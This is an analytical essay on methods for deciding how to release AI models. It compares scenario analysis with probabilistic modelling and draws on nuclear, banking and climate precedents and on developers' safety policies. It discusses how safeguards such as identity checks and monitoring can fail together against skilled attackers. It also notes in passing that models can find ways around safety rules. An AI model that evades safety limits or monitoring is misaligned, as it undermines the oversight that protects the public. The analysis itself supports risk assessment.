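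This matters for reading Landolt and colleagues, whose headline result is that a defender-only window is best in 80 to 95 per cent of draws. They also report the window's average gain in defender welfare over a public release, which supports their result. The smallest average gain, for the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, is 1.31, while the delay penalty for the median window of 11 weeks is 0.55. The average gains are somewhat overstated, because they too use the best window length for each draw.

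### Averaging an input too early

The two methods can rank options differently when harm rises faster than its cause. Suppose that under one release option the attackers' lead over defenders is equally likely to be 0 or 4, and that harm is the square of the lead. A central scenario based on the average lead of 2 gives a harm of 4, so it favours this option over a rival that causes a harm of 6 for certain. A probabilistic model averages the two possible harms, 0 and 16, to get 8, so it favours the rival.

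A team that reports both scenarios avoids this error. Its table shows 0 against 6 in one row and 16 against 6 in the other, so readers can see that the ranking depends on the lead. They can also work out that the rival is better when the chance of the large lead is above 6/16, or 37.5 per cent.

The error therefore comes from relying on a single central scenario, which is common practice. *Scenario Analysis, Decision Trees and Simulation for Cost Benefit Analysis* (2013), a study of cargo screening, describes scenario analysis as often considering the best, worst and average outcomes. The "average" outcome is misleading if the analyst computes it from average inputs. A sampled model has the same problem if its builders replace a distribution with its mean before a step where harm rises at an increasing rate, which they may be tempted to do to save computing time.

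Commey handles this correctly. In that model, harm also rises faster as the attackers' lead grows, and there are four possible situations under controlled access: neither side has a substitute, only the attackers do, only the defenders do, or both do. Commey calculates the harm in each situation and weights it by the discounted time spent in it. With the baseline values, the harm from sophisticated adversaries is 1.62, whereas using the average lead would give 1.47.

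Open weights don't have this problem, because both sides have the system from the first day and the lead never changes. The shortcut would have made controlled access look better without changing the result for open weights. Safeguarded open weights would still come out ahead, but by 0.20 instead of 0.35.

### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a developer protects vetted access with identity checks and monitoring, each of which misses 10 per cent of attackers. Another arrangement lets 3 per cent of attackers through. If the two safeguards fail independently, 1 per cent of attackers get past both, so vetted access is better. If every attacker who gets past one also gets past the other, 10 per cent get through and the other arrangement is better. The other arrangement becomes better once monitoring misses more than 30 per cent of the attackers who have passed the identity check.

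The ranking can also reverse because some attackers are better than others, even if the safeguards share no technical fault. Suppose 10 of every 100 attackers are professionals, whom each safeguard misses 64 per cent of the time, and the other 90 are amateurs, whom each misses 4 per cent of the time. Each safeguard still misses 10 per cent of attackers overall (6.4 professionals and 3.6 amateurs). But both safeguards miss about 4.1 professionals and 0.14 amateurs, which is 4.2 per cent of all attackers. The rival at 3 per cent is now better, even though the safeguards fail independently within each group.

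A sampled model that draws the two overall failure rates independently would give about 1 per cent, however wide its distributions. A scenario table with separate rows for professionals and amateurs would show that nearly all the failures involve professionals. The table would give the 4.2 per cent only if somebody supplied the proportions, but it would help the developer find the right problem. Each professional probably also does more damage than an amateur, so even 4.2 per cent probably understates the weakness.

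Dependence between safeguards can also reduce risk. If a developer designs the monitoring to catch the tricks that get past identity checks, the two could fail together in fewer than 1 per cent of cases.

Anterola and colleagues' exposure factors could contain this mistake, because the team calculates each one by multiplying four of its own judgements and adding leakage. The team reduces the problem by estimating separate factors for five levels of attacker skill, but concedes that its model of an attack leaves out the links between stages.

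The team also treats types of crime as separate, although passwords stolen through phishing can be the first step in a ransomware attack on a company. A safety filter that made phishing harder would also prevent some ransomware. Adding up the types separately leaves out this benefit, so the model could rank a filtered API too low compared with options that restrict who gets access.

### Two models of the defender-first window

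Landolt and colleagues find a defender-first window best in their main case, and so does Commey. Only one of the two models uses sampling, but they also differ in many other ways, so their agreement is not necessarily independent confirmation.

| Feature | Landolt and colleagues | Commey |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers during the window | Stay on the previous AI model throughout | May find a substitute at any time |
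| Defenders during the window | One defender, who patches for everyone | Selected defenders, with about half the reach of full release |
| Casual misuse and permanent loss | Not included | Included |
| Period | 48 weeks | Indefinite, with later years discounted |
| Best window in the main case | 24 weeks | 1.72 years |
| How often a window is best | 80–95% of draws | 31% of 2,048 evenly spaced cases |

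The percentages in the last row aren't comparable, because only Landolt and colleagues' share estimates a probability, and Commey also includes controlled access as an option. Excluding the cases that controlled access or minimally restricted weights win makes the comparison slightly closer. The window then beats immediate safeguarded release in about 42 per cent of Commey's remaining cases, which is still only about half of Landolt and colleagues' lowest share.

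Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what attackers can do during the window. In Landolt and colleagues' game, a 24-week window gives 24 weeks of protection. If attackers find substitutes at Commey's baseline rate, the same window gives an average of only 19 weeks of protection, because some attackers find substitutes before it ends.

| Attackers' average wait for a substitute | Average protection from a 24-week window |
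|---|---|
| No substitute available | 24 weeks |
| About 13 months (Commey's baseline) | 19 weeks |
| 4 months | 13 weeks |
| 1 month | 4 weeks |

The loss from the delay is 1.2 in Landolt and colleagues' units in every row, because the laboratory always waits 24 weeks. They estimate that 24 weeks of protection increases welfare by 3.48. If that gain shrank in proportion to the protected weeks, the window would become worse than an immediate release once the average wait fell below about nine weeks. This is a rough estimate, because some weeks of protection are worth more than others and a laboratory that noticed a substitute could end the window early. Still, it suggests that a window could be better than an immediate release even with the four-month lag that researchers have measured for open models, though 24 weeks would probably be too long.

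If attackers in Commey's model never find a substitute, as in Landolt and colleagues' game, the window is no longer the best option. With the other baseline values unchanged, controlled access has a welfare of −0.50, compared with −0.80 for a two-year window. A restriction that attackers can't get around protects people for as long as it lasts, so there is little reason to end it after two years. Controlled access stays ahead unless attackers find a substitute in less than about six or seven years on average.

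Landolt and colleagues can't reach this conclusion because their game has no equivalent option. Their embargo also keeps the new model from defenders. The closest option is a 48-week window, but the game ends when the window does, so no player decides whether to keep access restricted afterwards.

The two papers support each other less than they seem to, because the case for a window weakens when substitutes are added in one model and when they are removed in the other. A laboratory could reasonably use Landolt and colleagues' game to think about the order in which to patch and release, and Commey's model to think about whether to publish the weights.

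Each model also makes simplifications that bias its result in a known direction. Commey ignores substitutes that unselected defenders find during the window, which understates the window's value if those defenders find them quickly. In Landolt and colleagues' game, the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got with each flaw, which no real security team can. Landolt and colleagues accept that this overstates the defence but argue that it doesn't affect the choice of release policy, because the protection comes from the difference between the two sides' AI models. That is plausible, but they solve only the version in which the defender sees everything.

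### Why more draws don't help

Drawing more samples reduces only the error that comes from using a limited number of draws. Suppose a window beats immediate release by an average of 1 unit in a sampled model, with a standard deviation of 4 between draws. The 95 per cent margin is ±0.64 with 150 draws and ±0.064 with 15,000. But if the model leaves out substitutes that would reduce the window's advantage by 1.5 units, the true difference is −0.5, and the extra draws only make the team more confident in the wrong option.

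The review *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) lists structural assumptions as a limitation of probabilistic models. Scenario analysis has the same limitation. Running 20,000 cases instead of Commey's 2,048 would locate the boundaries between policies more precisely, but every case would still assume that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently.

Ordinary sensitivity tests don't solve this either, because they can only vary what is already in the model. Landolt and colleagues tested the five weekly success rates with the Morris method, which changes one input at a time from many starting points and records how much the result changes. The rates for building and testing patches had the largest effects on attack success and on the defender's welfare, and the rate at which attackers turn a published patch into an exploit had the smallest. Each effect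 also varied a lot with the starting point, so the rates interact, and changing one of them from a single baseline would be misleading.

The test helped identify which estimates needed the most care, but it could not show whether substitutes matter because the game has no input for them.

A sensitivity test can also vary an input that doesn't affect the conclusion. Anterola and colleagues changed the success rates of two stages of a network attack and found that the chance of completing the whole attack ranged from about 5 to 12 per cent. But their harm totals instead use the 60 per cent that Claude Mythos Preview achieved in a simulated attack. The team points this out, but a reader who saw only the range might think the totals had passed a sensitivity test.

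Each team can borrow a test from the other method. A scenario team can work out which probabilities would reverse its ranking, as in the break-even calculations above. If the ranking reverses only when attackers are at least 95 per cent likely to have a substitute, it is fairly safe. A sampling team can run the whole model with a disputed mechanism turned on, then off, and report the two rankings separately. For a window, that mechanism would be attackers finding substitutes before it closes.

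If the two versions disagree, the team could give each one a weight. Suppose it puts 70 per cent on a version where the window is better by 2 units and 30 per cent on one where it is worse by 5. The average is 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1, so the window comes out slightly worse even though the team thinks it is probably the better option. Weighting works only when both versions measure the outcome in the same units. Landolt and colleagues measure welfare in weeks of damage from a fully exposed flaw, while Commey's units have no meaning outside its model, so the two papers' results can't be meaningfully averaged.

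### What a fair test would involve

Landolt and colleagues' model differs from Commey's in too many other ways for a comparison of the two to be a test of sampling against scenario analysis. A fair test would give both teams the same options, equations, parameter ranges and outcome measure. If the rankings still differed, the difference would come from the methods themselves, for instance from the weights that one team used and the other refused to supply.

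The teams should also start from the same scenarios. Touzet and colleagues explain that deterministic safety analysis in other industries uses a limited set of severe but credible failures, chosen in advance. If one team studied only those failures while the other also sampled ordinary years, any difference in ranking might come from the choice of cases. In a second round, each team could choose its own scenarios, since using either method well includes noticing which ones are missing.

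Agreement between the teams wouldn't show that either was right, and real releases provide little help because nobody sees the outcome of the options the developer rejected. A more practical test would use a simulated world whose rules the organisers know and the teams don't. Each team would get the same incomplete evidence and the same amount of time to choose a release option. The organisers could then run every option and measure how much more harm each team's choice caused than the best one. Some of the worlds should contain a mechanism that the evidence barely hints at, such as a leak that gives everyone access at once, because the main weakness of both methods is that they can leave out mechanisms.

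Such a test would need to be large. If scenario teams picked the best option half the time and sampling teams picked it 60 per cent of the time, the organisers would need about 385 decisions from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer if they gave both groups the same simulated worlds, or if they scored the size of each mistake instead of counting right and wrong choices.

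Nobody seems to have published a test like this for AI releases. The closest comparisons are from shipping. The cargo-screening study compares scenario analysis, decision trees and simulation as ways to choose between policies, with the results in money. *Evaluating Different Cost-Benefit Analysis Methods for Port Security Operations* (2013) makes a similar comparison for ports. Both describe a scenario analysis limited to three or four scenarios, so their findings would be weak evidence about methods that run thousands of cases. The effects of AI release decisions are also harder to measure, because nobody can count the attackers who would have used an unreleased model, whereas port staff can count the lorries they search and the contraband they find.

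## Scenarios and probabilities in nuclear safety, finance and climate policy

Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and climate scientists have argued for decades about when to use fixed scenarios and when to use probabilities. Unlike AI developers, they have sometimes been able to compare an analysis with what happened next.

### Reactors

Before a nuclear plant can operate, its designers must show that it survives a short list of severe but credible failures, called design-basis accidents. A standard example is a broken pipe that lets the reactor's cooling water escape. The analyst assumes that the pipe breaks at the same time as the most damaging single failure of a safety system, then calculates whether the emergency cooling still prevents damage to the fuel. As Touzet and colleagues explain, the result is a pass or a fail, with no estimate of how often such a pipe breaks. The pessimistic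 assumptions provide a margin of safety, which is also the reasoning behind OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss.

The list doesn't show how safe the plant is overall. In 1957 an American study put an upper limit on the damage from a large reactor accident but gave no probability, because experts didn't think they could estimate one. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission started a study to try to estimate it. One of the commission's officials, Stephen Hanauer, wondered whether they should dare to attempt it before they really knew how, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

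The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400, in 1975. About 60 people worked on it under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. No commercial reactor of the type they studied had ever had a core melt, so they used event trees and fault trees to estimate the probability of one from the probabilities of smaller failures. They had data on pumps, pipes and valves, and on mistakes by operators and maintenance staff. They then combined possible releases of radioactivity with weather and population data, which gave 140,000 cases.

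The Reactor Safety Study estimated one core melt per 20,000 years of operation for each reactor, or a 1 in 200 chance each year for 100 reactors. It judged its accident probabilities to be accurate to within about a factor of five. Its summary put the chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident with 1,000 or more deaths at 1 in a million a year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many people.

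The NRC appointed a panel of seven, including earlier critics and defenders of the study, to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) couldn't tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty, but couldn't say by how much. The data were thin, some of the statistical methods were wrong, and the team had dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safety systems at once. These faults could make the estimate too low. The team had also often chosen cautious values of the kind regulators prefer and had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which could make the estimate too high. Cautious inputs suit a pass-or-fail test, but they make the results of a model meant to be realistic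 hard to interpret.

There was too little operating experience to test the study's estimate. Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 reactor-years for the largest commercial reactors, with no core melt. That record rules out only probabilities above about 1 in 100 per reactor-year, 200 times the estimate.

The NRC withdrew its support for the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable, according to a statement quoted by WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power. But the panel had called fault trees and event trees sound and wanted the NRC to use them more, especially to find out which kinds of accident mattered most. It advised against relying on absolute probabilities without adequate data. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already shown.

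In March 1979, six months after the panel reported, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, letting cooling water escape, and the operators misunderstood the problem and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this finding. The study had therefore been useful for ranking the causes of accidents, even though its estimate of total risk was unreliable.

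The accident is also some evidence about the total probability of a core melt. If the study's estimate was right, the chance of a core melt in 300 reactor-years was about 1.5 per cent. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report by the firm Science Applications, agreed that the error range was far too narrow but found that the study's estimate was most likely 12 times too high. The chance would then have been about 0.13 per cent. One partial melt can't show which estimate is right, but it makes the lower one less believable.

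US regulators have since used both kinds of analysis. An NRC policy statement (1995) called for more probabilistic assessment to complement the fixed requirements. On 25 March 2026 the agency approved Part 53, a voluntary alternative route to a licence (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). Probabilistic assessment has a prominent role in Part 53, according to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 53* page. The American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule Overview and Implications* says that the rule departs from the traditional requirement that a reactor must stay safe if any single component fails. Part 53 still includes requirements for design-basis accidents (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026), so after 50 years of better data, probabilities have only partly replaced the fixed scenarios.

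### Banks

Banks measure everyday risk with value-at-risk models. If a bank has a one-day 95 per cent value-at-risk of $1 million, it expects to lose more than $1 million on about one day in twenty. The figure does not measure how much more. A related measure, expected shortfall, is the average loss on those days.

Both measures usually depend on past prices, so a long calm period makes a bank look safe. Supervisors therefore also run stress tests, in which every bank calculates its losses under the same severe scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices. The International Monetary Fund began testing banks this way in the late 1990s.

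In 1999 the economist Jeremy Berkowitz, then at the US Federal Reserve, argued that stress tests without probabilities were hard to use. A bank that learns it would lose $50 million in some scenario can't tell whether to sell assets, hold more capital or do nothing. He proposed giving each stress scenario a probability and adding the scenarios to the bank's ordinary risk model, so that a single distribution covered both ordinary and stress outcomes.

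For illustration, suppose that a bank's ordinary losses follow a bell curve with a 99 per cent value-at-risk of $10 million, and that a stress scenario would cost it $50 million.

| Probability given to the stress scenario | 99% value-at-risk | Average loss in the worst 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Not included | $10 million | $11 million |
| 0.5% | $11 million | $31 million |
| 2% | $50 million | $50 million |

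The scenario now affects the bank's main risk figures, as Berkowitz wanted. But the value-at-risk is $11 million if the scenario's probability is 0.5 per cent and $50 million if it is 2 per cent, and no bank can estimate the chance of a rare crisis that precisely. Expected shortfall is a better measure here because it changes less abruptly.

Both tools did badly in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. The Swiss bank UBS reported that its trading losses exceeded its 99 per cent value-at-risk on 29 days in 2007, when two or three would have been normal. Stress tests were too mild. In 2009 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, found that banks' scenarios before the crisis had typically produced losses of no more than a quarter's earnings. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England recalled a banker explaining that nobody ran harsher tests because, in a shock that severe,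 the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to step in anyway. AI developers who choose the scenarios for their own releases have a similar incentive to avoid severe ones.

A better stress test followed in 2009, when US supervisors applied the same two scenarios to the 19 largest American bank holding companies. They told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion, and many economists credit the exercise with helping to restore confidence. The supervisors also did roughly what Berkowitz had asked by reporting that forecasters' surveys implied about a 15 per cent chance of an economy at least as weak as in the harsher scenario. Unemployment in 2009 was higher than that scenario had assumed, but the test was still useful because it set a clear minimum for capital and required banks below it to act.

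### Central banks

The US Federal Reserve's staff have given its policy committee alternative economic scenarios since the mid-1990s, and later added charts showing the probability of different growth rates. The scenarios and charts were not connected, so committee members could not find out how likely a scenario was or what might cause the bad outcomes on the charts. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to link them.

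They turn each scenario j into a probability distribution pⱼ(y) for an outcome y, such as growth. They then take a separate forecast distribution, the reference, and have a computer find the weights αⱼ that bring the mixture

f(y) = α₀p₀(y) + α₁p₁(y) + … + α_J p_J(y)

as close to the reference as possible. The weights add up to 1, and scenario 0 is the staff's central forecast.

Adrian and colleagues apply this to the scenarios of December 2007, the month the recession began, using two forecasts from the time as references. A forecast by staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who were in daily contact with financial markets, implied a 25 per cent chance that the economy would shrink over the next year. A survey of professional forecasters implied a 7 per cent chance.

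| Scenario | Growth forecast for 2008 | Weight, New York staff as reference | Weight, survey as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 1.3% | 24% | 31% |
| Greater housing correction | 0.9% | 1% | 1% |
| Credit crunch | −0.4% | 24% | 1% |
| Stronger domestic demand | 1.7% | 24% | 31% |
| More room to grow | 1.9% | 24% | 31% |
| Greater cost pressure | 1.2% | 1% | 1% |
| Interest rates as markets expected | 1.6% | 3% | 3% |

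The credit crunch has a weight of 24 per cent with one reference and 1 per cent with the other, although the scenarios are identical. The method therefore turns disagreement about probabilities into disagreement about which reference to use. The choice also mattered in the calm conditions of December 2018, when a recession caused by financial trouble had a weight of 7 per cent with one reference and 0.3 per cent with another.

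Adrian and colleagues warn that the weights are generally not probabilities. The housing scenario got a weight of 1 per cent because its growth forecast was so close to the central one that it added little to the mixture, so the low weight doesn't mean a housing slump was unlikely. The weights would be probabilities only if all the distributions came from the same model and the scenarios covered every possibility without overlapping.

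The four weights of 24 per cent are equal because no scenario may get more weight than the central forecast. Adrian and colleagues include this rule to reflect the forecast's special status, but it affects the results a good deal. When the survey is the reference, the "more room to grow" scenario alone matches the survey better than the whole mixture does, but the rule stops the method from giving that scenario more weight than the forecast.

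The method is more convincing as a check for missing scenarios. With the New York reference, even the best mixture gave too little probability to a severe downturn, because the staff had not written a bad enough scenario. The recession that followed was much worse than the credit-crunch scenario. An AI developer could make the same check if it had a trustworthy distribution of harm to compare its scenarios with. But if it took that distribution from a sampled risk model, the weights would depend on all the model's assumptions.

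Some central banks have instead published scenarios without probabilities. In April 2025 the Bank of Canada replaced its central forecast with two scenarios and did not say which was more likely, because American trade policy was so uncertain that a single forecast would have looked falsely precise.

### Climate

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse-gas emissions up to 2100. They combined different assumptions about population, economic growth and technology. The IPCC did not assign probabilities to the scenarios or call any of them the most likely. In its next assessment, it used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100.

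In *Nature* in 2001, the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected to climate scenarios published without probabilities. A planner deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know whether warming of 5.8 °C is about as likely as 3 °C or far less likely. Schneider argued that if the experts didn't estimate the probabilities, users who knew less about the subject would assign their own. Many would probably treat all the scenarios as equally likely, although nobody had chosen them to be.

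Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had helped lead the work on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements, and that the twenty-first century can't be repeated. Population, income and technology also influence one another, so analysts can't sample them independently. Grübler and Nakićenović feared that subjective probabilities would create a false impression of expert agreement and hide the real uncertainty.

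Their point about interdependence is a good argument against sampling inputs as if they were independent, but a model can include the links between them. Their stronger point is that emissions depend on what people decide. A government choosing a climate policy shouldn't treat its own choice as a matter of chance. The sea-wall planner has no control over world emissions, so Schneider's objection is much stronger for that decision. A developer choosing a release option is in both positions, because it controls its own choice but not how quickly attackers find a substitute.

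Schneider's prediction came true in a way with a later scenario, RCP8.5. It was the highest of four pathways that climate scientists adopted around 2011, and assumed a large increase in coal use and no climate policy. Many studies described it as "business as usual", which readers took to mean the most likely future. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that this was misleading, because coal use was no longer rising as the scenario assumed and existing policies pointed to about 3 °C of warming. They wanted researchers to present it as an unlikely worst case.

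Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues disagreed later that year. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within about 1 per cent of the RCP8.5 figure and argued that the scenario was still useful for planning up to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters replied that a match with past emissions did not make the later part of the scenario plausible. The disagreement was partly about time horizons, since a pathway can be a reasonable guide to 2040 but a poor one to 2100. In 2021 the IPCC described the likelihood of such high emissions as low.

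RCP8.5 remains useful for studying the effects of very high warming. The mistake was to give a conditional scenario a label that implied a probability nobody had estimated. The word "baseline" can have the same effect in a release analysis. Commey's baseline values are only illustrative, but a reader could easily mistake the ranking they produce for the expected outcome.

### What five industries have in common

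Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine fixed requirements with probabilities, in different proportions.

| Industry | Fixed scenarios or requirements | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Design-basis accidents | Estimates of core damage, release of radioactivity and harm to the public |
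| Aviation | An airliner must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | A grid of likelihood and severity for other hazards |
| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for software flaws, which mostly ignore the chance of an attack | Simulations of yearly losses in money |
| Finance | Stress tests | Value-at-risk and expected shortfall |
| US Navy submarines | Verified evidence that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Mainly new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

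The survey describes what these industries do, but it doesn't show that combining methods made them safer, as it includes no similar industries that used only one method. The cybersecurity example is also weaker than the others because a severity score is not a scenario that a system must survive.

The submarine programme is a good test of Touzet and colleagues' claim that scenarios without estimates can't support real trade-offs. The Navy doesn't use probabilities to certify submarines, because nobody can verify the numbers, and it treats a watertight hull as non-negotiable. It doesn't need to know how likely flooding is, because it isn't deciding how much flooding risk to accept for a cheaper boat. So the claim holds when people want to balance one risk against another, or against a cost, but scenarios alone can enforce a limit. A developer could use them the same way to rule out any release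 option that fails a required test.

### Where the comparison with AI releases fails

Engineers know a reactor's design and have failure records for its parts, and banks have long histories of prices and losses, but AI developers have nothing comparable for a new model.

Touzet and colleagues conclude that design-basis accidents would not work for advanced AI. General-purpose models can do too many things for anyone to write a complete and stable list of credible accidents. Models can also find ways around safety rules, so a limit that held in testing may not hold later. And nobody can safely stage some of the worst outcomes, such as a loss of human control, to see whether the safeguards work. They nevertheless argue that the most severe risks call for guarantees instead of probabilities, and they want more research into provably safe AI systems. No current model could meet such a standard.

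Feedback on AI releases is also much slower. A bank can compare its value-at-risk with the actual result about 250 times a year, so UBS's 29 bad days showed within months that its model was wrong. A developer that releases three major models a year gets three results, and most of the harm may come later or go unreported. Lewis and colleagues observed that people's subjective odds can be very accurate when they have a lot of experience, as in horse racing, where the final betting odds match the results well over time. Nobody has that much experience with AI releases.

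Cybersecurity is the closest comparison, and it has the weakest data of the five. Many companies don't publish their losses. Attacks spread between connected systems, and attackers change their methods when defences improve, so past records go out of date.

The industries also differ in the risks of waiting for evidence. If the Navy lacks proof that a submarine is sound, it can keep the boat safely in port. Withholding an AI model may leave defenders without it while attackers use a substitute. A rule that blocks every release without proof of safety therefore favors an option that has its own risks, although it may still be right for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe.

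Part of the engineering approach does carry over. Identity checks, monitoring software and the servers that hold the weights are engineered systems, and a developer can record how often each one fails. It could use those records to estimate how often an unauthorised person gets access to a hosted model, much as Rasmussen's team used data on pumps and valves. The estimate would still depend on how attackers adapt, and it would miss undetected failures, but it would have better support than an expert's guess. The method doesn't help with open weights, which run without these systems.

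## How developers and regulators choose releases now

AI developers mostly decide how to release a model by checking it against fixed requirements, as reactor designers did for safety before the 1970s. Their safety policies list abilities that would make a model dangerous and the protections each ability requires. They rarely estimate how likely a model is to cause harm.

### If-then commitments

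Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, explains them in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and will delay release or further development until it does. His main example is a model that can advise someone well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may offer this model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to reach them.

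A capability threshold ties release decisions to a conditional scenario. Below the threshold, the developer may choose any release option. Above it, the developer can't publish the weights, because anyone who has them can undo the safeguards, and can offer a public API only if its safeguards withstand determined users. The commitment doesn't require an estimate of when a model will reach the threshold, so people who expect that next year and people who never expect it can both accept it.

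Developers can't directly test whether a model could help a novice carry out a biological attack, since the ideal experiment would have novices build and release a weapon. They use easier tests instead, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly is probably far from the threshold for extra protections. A good score is harder to interpret, because answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through laboratory work. Developers can leave a margin for error by applying the protections when tests suggest that a model is near the threshold.

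If-then commitments rule out some releases but don't rank the rest, and they don't account for what people lose when a developer withholds a model. In the break-in example, a commitment against publishing any model that can hack would rule out the best option if criminals had a substitute and companies fixed flaws quickly. The approach suits weapons risks better than hacking risks, because few people need weapons advice from a model to protect themselves. Karnofsky accepts that whether any commitment is wise depends on the details of the risk.

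### Thresholds stated as risk

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Both examples come from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024). They think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because a capability matters only for the harm it might cause, and that harm also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well society is prepared. But they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide releases. They recommend that companies set a risk threshold, use a risk model to find the capability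 level at which a model would exceed it, and then rely mainly on tests of that capability.

Suppose a regulator accepts at most $5 million a year of added harm from one model. Suppose also that 1,000 people a year attempt a certain attack, and each successful attack causes $2 million of damage.

| Model's ability | Rise in attackers' success rate (percentage points) | Added harm without safeguards | Share of misuse that safeguards must block |
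|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | $2 million | None |
| Medium | 0.5 | $10 million | 50% |
| High | 2 | $40 million | 87.5% |

The capability threshold lies between low and medium ability, and the last column shows the protection a model needs at each level. With 3,000 attackers instead of 1,000, even the low-ability model would add $6 million and exceed the limit. With 300 attackers, the medium-ability model would add $3 million and need no safeguards. Where the regulator sets the threshold therefore still depends on an uncertain estimate of the number of attackers.

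Koessler and colleagues still see advantages in setting a risk limit first. A company that has finished an expensive model has a strong incentive to judge its risk acceptable, and an existing limit makes that harder. Measuring every risk in the same unit also helps a company avoid being strict about biological risks and lax about hacking. The researchers concede that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates of risk. Somebody must also decide how much harm the benefits of AI can justify, and they think regulators are the most legitimate choice.

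### What three developers have written

By December 2025, twelve companies had safety policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The table compares three of the policies: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

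| Developer and version | Capabilities covered | Consequence of crossing a threshold | Definition of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI self-improvement | "High" models need safeguards before release, and "Critical" models need them during development too | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
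| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Known and new chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Anthropic's own planned protections, plus stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry | Existential threats or destabilisation of global systems, with no figure |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | Misuse, machine-learning research, misalignment | Stronger security and safeguards | "Severe harm", with no figure |

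Anthropic defines one threshold numerically. It would treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research staff at a cost within a factor of five of the staff's, or if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. Both criteria describe capabilities, not the probability of harm.

The companies also measure capability against different baselines. For its "High" level in biology, OpenAI compares a novice using the model with a novice using the tools of 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. Comparing against an old, fixed baseline counts all the small increases in capability since then, but it leaves out the substitutes available today.

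### Missing probabilities

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its rivals would score 51 per cent.

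All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk they would accept. Meta did best with 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. xAI gave a figure of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI gave the one in the table. Neither specified what probability of such harm it would accept.

None of the companies set a measurable limit for its safeguards, such as a rule that attempts to trick a model must succeed less than 1% of the time. Without such a limit, outsiders can't tell whether a vetted service or a public API meets the company's own standard.

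The scores are based on what companies have written, not what they do, and the scoring involved judgement. One of the scorers, Malcolm Murray, led the work on the cyber risk models described earlier, and the criteria reward companies for putting numbers on risk. If Koessler and colleagues are right that the estimates are unreliable, a low score for leaving out a probability is weak evidence that a company is careless. But Koessler and colleagues also wanted companies to define a risk threshold before setting capability thresholds, and no company seems to have done that publicly. Stelling and colleagues scored an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, though the current one doesn't state a risk tolerance as a probability either.

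### Comparing risk with competitors

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that by October 2025 at least six companies were judging their own risk partly against their competitors' models. OpenAI, for example, may relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards, but it promises to do so only if the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully rise. It also promises to announce the change and to stay more protective than the other developer.

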